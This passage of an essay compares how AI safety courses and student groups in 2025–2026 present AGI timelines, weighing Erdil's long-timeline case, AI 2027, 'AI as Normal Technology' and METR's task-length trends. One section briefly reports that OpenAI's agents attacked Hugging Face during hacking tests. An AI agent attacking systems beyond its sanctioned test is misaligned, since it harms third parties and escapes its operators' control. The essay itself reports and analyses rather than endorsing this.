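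The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better evidence than the views of either group. Its median expert gives a date of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century. That is within the 30 years that the past sceptics Toner describes wanted to rule out, which supports her argument. But BlueDot overstates the agreement when it writes in its blurb for the essay that rapid AI progress has become "mainstream expert consensus", because the panel also gives considerable weight to dates after 2065.

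### The case for several decades

The February session assigned *Why Do People Disagree About When Powerful AI Will Arrive?* by Hastings-Woodhouse. She writes that most experts think AGI is possible and would be transformative, but that their predictions for its arrival range from a couple of years away to more than two decades. She tries to identify the disagreements behind that range.

The most detailed argument for long timelines, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), was optional reading. Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses him as its example of long timelines, but he points out that most people outside AI would find his view quite aggressive.

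Erdil bases his forecast on the trend in Nvidia's revenue, because the company sells chips to most of the AI industry and publishes its accounts every quarter. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, and extending the trend in labour's share of the American economy would give a timeline of a century or more. He estimates that people in jobs that can be done from home earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years.

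Erdil expects growth to slow first. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In the path he finds most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If $20 trillion is seven doublings away and the first takes a year, reaching it would take seven years at a steady growth rate, but 26 years with this slowdown.

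Nvidia's revenue growth hadn't slowed by the summer of 2026. Fortune reported in August that its quarterly revenue had risen 106% in a year, to $96.2 billion. At that rate, its annual revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, about when Erdil had calculated it would if the trend didn't slow. One year of growth doesn't refute a forecast about the next twenty years, but students who find his argument convincing can check it against Nvidia's revenue as new figures come out.

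A commenter objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not the work they get out of it. This is a weakness, since companies can buy chips in the hope of future returns. Elsewhere in the essay, Erdil gives a better number, estimating that AI earned roughly $10,000 a year per top-end chip, about what the average person in the world produces. He also estimated that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously.

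His most important disagreement with people who have short timelines is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms so fast that progress takes off without many more chips. He doubts this because he thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, experiments need chips and data as well as ideas, and many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. He says these arguments "are not very strong", and gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without much more hardware.

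Erdil also relies on Moravec's paradox, that machines often struggle with things people find easy. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks like online research. So he expects AI to need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers it replaces. If present price trends continue, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. Erdil uses the same figure for a brain's computing power as Cotra, but he uses it to estimate the cost of running AI workers rather than training one model.

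The February session's other optional readings include "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), in which the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, surroundings and a culture, so a mind can't improve itself in isolation. None of these sceptical texts is in the April copy. Even in February, someone who did only the core reading could have learned that people disagree without seeing any calculations from people who expect slower progress.

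### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Several courses assign AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" as a pair. Both came out in April 2025. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, is a story about the next few years. In the story, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, a race between the United States and China discourages caution, and superhuman systems follow. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

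Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up a Harvard class on the two texts in 2025, explain the dispute clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that however fast AI develops, safety-critical fields will adopt it slowly, because mistakes there have serious consequences and nobody can fully explain what the systems do. They also distrust benchmarks, since a model can score in the top 10% on the bar exam without being a competent lawyer. They expect people to stay in control, and they want governments to make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

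AI 2027 replies that AI, unlike electricity, might improve itself. Someone in the class objected that the story's dates were unrealistic because new technology takes time to adopt. Wang answered that the danger in the story comes from competition and from AI used in narrow areas, possibly only inside the AI companies, so it doesn't depend on public adoption.

Wang is right, and this limits what students can learn from the pairing. Hospitals could take thirty years to adopt AI without slowing a company that uses it to write code. The obstacles that could slow the company are the shortage of chips for experiments and the messiness of research, both of which Erdil describes. His essay, which BlueDot made optional, is therefore a better test of the 2027 date than "AI as Normal Technology".

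The class also asked why the story is so specific. Chooi and colleagues answer that it describes one possible future, and not necessarily the most likely one. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, has an 11% chance of coming true in full. The story's authors know this, but readers may still remember the year in the title as a prediction.

The two teams later wrote the "Common Ground" essay together. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if built and deployed in the near future. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They disagree mostly about how soon the stronger systems could arrive, so the essay can help a discussion group identify that as the key question, though it can't settle it.

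The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. By September 2025 its timelines had become slightly longer, according to Chooi and colleagues. The group then published a forecasting model with a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029. Three months later, in spring 2026, he moved it to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. Their reasons included a new version of METR's measurements and results from newly tested models.

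In those three months, Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from almost four years to a little over two. The date isn't a forecast of AGI, because a company could pass this milestone while people still decided what to research. A course that assigned AI 2027 throughout this period would have given every cohort the same story, regardless of what its authors believed at the time.

### The course after the Hugging Face incident

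In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. By late September, the first unit of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course included a new session on responding to the incident.

The second unit now covers how progress could accelerate "from here". The fourth has a session on "Pacing and alternative strategies", probably prompted in part by Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. That unit also has a session called "Examining the objections", after which participants write their own assessment of the situation.

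The outline gives only session titles, so it shows that BlueDot included objections but not whether any of them concern timelines. Participants reach the objections after three units on the race to AGI, the speed of progress and the ways AI could cause harm. Students at Columbia had complained about a similar order in 2023, though in AGI Strategy the objections at least come before the unit on careers.

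### How BlueDot advertises the shorter course

For people with less time, BlueDot Impact offers *The Future of AI*, a free online course open to anyone, with no group discussions. In June 2026, its page listed the course as two hours long and had one quotation, from Amodei: "AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027." Another version of the page lists the course as 90 minutes long and puts Amodei's sentence above two quotations about risk, from the head of Google DeepMind and the president of the European Commission. That version is probably later, because on it BlueDot Impact claims to have trained 10,000 people, compared with 6,000 on the June page. *The Future of AI Course*, a listing on an effective altruism website, promises to explain "why really powerful AI could arrive this decade".

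Amodei meant more by "could" than its literal sense, in which even a 10% chance would qualify. A month later, according to Forethought, he wrote that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He runs Anthropic, so he has seen results that outsiders haven't, but he also benefits when investors believe him.

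Erdil's essay quotes the same phrase of Amodei's as one end of a range, with the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks there might be more than 100 years left, at the other. People who click on the advert for the short course see only Amodei's end of this range, though the optional reading in AGI Strategy gives both. The larger course's page has the same problem, because only one of its four quotations, Amodei's, has a date.

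BlueDot could make its advert more balanced, and still keep it short, by adding one line, such as the expert panel's median of 2050. The lessons behind the advert may be more balanced. The advert's imbalance most affects people who take only the short course, because they may never reach the readings on disagreement.

### What student groups assigned

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs an eight-week course with no work outside the weekly meetings, as campus organizers have recommended. In spring 2026, the first week after the machine learning primer was "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory", according to the group's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The summer version renames that week "Trends & Timelines" but keeps the same description, so the content probably didn't change. In both versions, students cover what drives scaling, how capabilities have changed, and forecasts of AGI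 based on the length of tasks that AI can complete.

The further readings in MIT AI Alignment's *Transformative AI and Current Trajectory* are mostly technical papers on how models improve with scale. They also include Alexander's review of biological anchors, the 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's claim that one AI system could suddenly race ahead of everyone else, and METR's study of 16 experienced programmers. METR found that AI tools made the programmers 19% slower at work on their own projects, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The study is small and its tools date from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now. It is still a good reading for a week on trends, because it gives students a reason not to trust their impression of how much AI is helping.

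Groups often copy one another's syllabi, and the version they copied can sometimes be identified. BASIS, at Berkeley, adapted its policy syllabus from that of AISST, at Harvard. The four readings in its first full week match those AISST assigned in spring 2025, down to the reading times. That summer, AISST had cut one of the four, shortened another from 21 minutes to five, and added "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", which examines whether progress can continue. Berkeley's students were therefore assigned the 2023 article on why progress was unlikely to slow down, but not the newer text. Berkeley's organizers did add a discussion of AI safety and security at the start. Neither group's list for that week includes a date for AGI. Toronto's course had no week on timelines.

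Copied wording is less informative, and the introduction to AI Safety UCI (2026), a syllabus from the University of California, Irvine, is nearly identical to that of BAIST (2024), from Brown. Either group may have taken it from a third, and the reading lists can differ even when the introductions match. At Harvard, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* (2026) lists expert predictions on AI progress and on when to expect "transformative impacts" among its topics, but the opening week of the group's other course, on policy, does not include them.

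At Columbia, a participant published notes on the autumn 2025 readings. The third week used Epoch AI's page of trends and METR's work on task length. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025) records that the computation used in training had grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that costs were growing 3,000-fold a year. The cost figure can't be right, because at that rate a training run that cost $1 million would cost $9 trillion two years later. It is probably a slip, but it remained in the published notes after a discussion of the page, so even a student who does the reading may learn the wrong number.

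The same participant handled the disagreement about dates much better in *CAIAC Papers Week 8* (2025). They contrast Narayanan's view that most technologies take decades to spread with the trends from week three, and call the choice between them "genuinely uncertain". They conclude that the field needs both near-term safety measures and longer-term research. They add that slow progress might not be safe either, because institutions could adapt even more slowly.

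### A professor's course at Harvard

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. The syllabus, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), discloses his OpenAI work as a potential conflict of interest. Applicants had to reproduce part of a published experiment before he admitted them. The course had few of the students Banerjee had worried about, who reached conclusions about AI without any background in it.

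In Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak opens with a chart of possible futures for the next decade, ranging from stagnation to utopia and catastrophe. OpenAI's o3 model generated the figures for economic growth and life expectancy, which Barak says are only illustrative. He also tells applicants that forecasters can be too cautious. Paul Christiano had given AI less than an 8% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one that summer. Barak also cites Christiano's 15% chance of a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, by 2030, but doesn't say how the Olympiad result should affect confidence in that forecast.

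Before Barak announced the readings, a commenter on *Call for suggestions* urged him to assign AI 2027 and METR's paper on task length. The commenter also expected many students to realize that AGI affected their life plans, and wanted Barak to have advice ready for them. He assigned both texts in the first week, together with "AI as Normal Technology".

He then showed the class two kinds of definition of AGI. AGI exists under the first when AI can do 90% of the remote jobs that take a top worker a week, and under the second when AI has replaced at least half of remote jobs. AI could meet the first definition years before the second, just as the first mass-produced electric car came out in 1996, years before many people drove one.

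METR found that the length of task AI can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. Chooi and colleagues write that four more years of this would give systems able to finish months-long software tasks "consistently". That word overstates the result, because METR counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The date also depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI could handle one-hour tasks in early 2025, it would reach tasks of one working month in mid-2029 by doubling every seven months, or in the second half of 2027 by doubling every four months, as more recent estimates suggest.

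In October, Barak spent a session on whether AI could improve itself. One question on his syllabus is whether AI research is "AI-complete", meaning that a system able to automate it could also automate everything else. If it is, AI research won't be automated before other work, and the sudden acceleration in AI 2027 becomes much less likely. This is Erdil's first objection to the software-only singularity. The required readings were by Davidson and his co-authors, who model such an acceleration, and by Epoch AI. The optional readings included Julian Schrittwieser's "The Case Against the Singularity" and his later essay about people's failure to understand exponential growth.

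There is a little evidence of what students took from these courses. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports 274 expressions of interest, a lot of reading that staff enforced only lightly, and an anonymous survey that 21 of 69 students answered. ChatGPT summarized the answers. According to the summary, students gained "more nuanced views on timelines and risks", and some wanted more encouragement to challenge contested claims. Given the low response rate and the fact that "nuanced" is ChatGPT's wording, the summary can't show whether any students changed their estimates of when AGI will arrive.

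The table compares what each course lists on timelines.

| Course and version | Core material | Optional material | Dates they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy, February 2026 | Hastings-Woodhouse; "Common Ground"; "Unresolved debates about the future of AI" | Erdil; Chollet; an essay on GPT-5 and missing agents | A couple of years to more than two decades; Erdil's median is about 2045 |
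| AGI Strategy, April 2026 | Pueyo; "The AI Revolution"; Toner | "Common Ground"; guides to AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"; "A new Moore's Law for AI agents" | Soon (Pueyo); 2040 (the survey Urban cites); within decades (Toner) |
| AGI Strategy, September 2026 | Sessions on acceleration, pacing and objections | None listed | None stated |
| The Future of AI, June 2026 | A two-hour course | None listed | Shortly after 2027 (the advert) |
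| MIT AI Alignment, spring and summer 2026 | Scaling, capability trends and task-length forecasts | Alexander; METR's programmer study; the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate | About 2050, in the forecast Alexander reviews |
| BASIS, autumn 2025 | An article on why progress is unlikely to slow down | None on timelines | None |
| Barak, autumn 2025 | AI 2027; "AI as Normal Technology"; METR; Davidson; Epoch AI | Essays for and against an intelligence explosion | 2027 to several decades |

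### What students hear away from the readings

In spring 2026, the MIT and Harvard student groups held a three-day workshop for people who had shown an interest in AI safety, many of them through reading groups. On the flight there, a student from Carnegie Mellon University wrote down some opinions, including that the world wouldn't end in five years and that people shouldn't drop out. The AI safety club at Carnegie Mellon rarely discussed these questions.

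*Are we cooked?* (2026), the student's account, describes "a lot of emphasis" on superintelligence arriving within two to six years. Several speakers thought AI might automate their research within two or three years. The two-to-six-year range is much narrower than the one in BlueDot's February readings or Barak's, and it excludes both Erdil's median and the expert panel's.

The student had always wanted an academic career and hadn't expected anyone to object, but people asked how much difference a doctorate could make if so little time was left. The student argued back on the bus, then felt oddly alone for several days and heard that others had felt the same after these workshops. Banerjee, who had described a similar retreat three years earlier, adopted his hosts' priorities. This student came home thinking that AI might well automate research soon, but was still unsure about superintelligence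 and still planned to go to graduate school.
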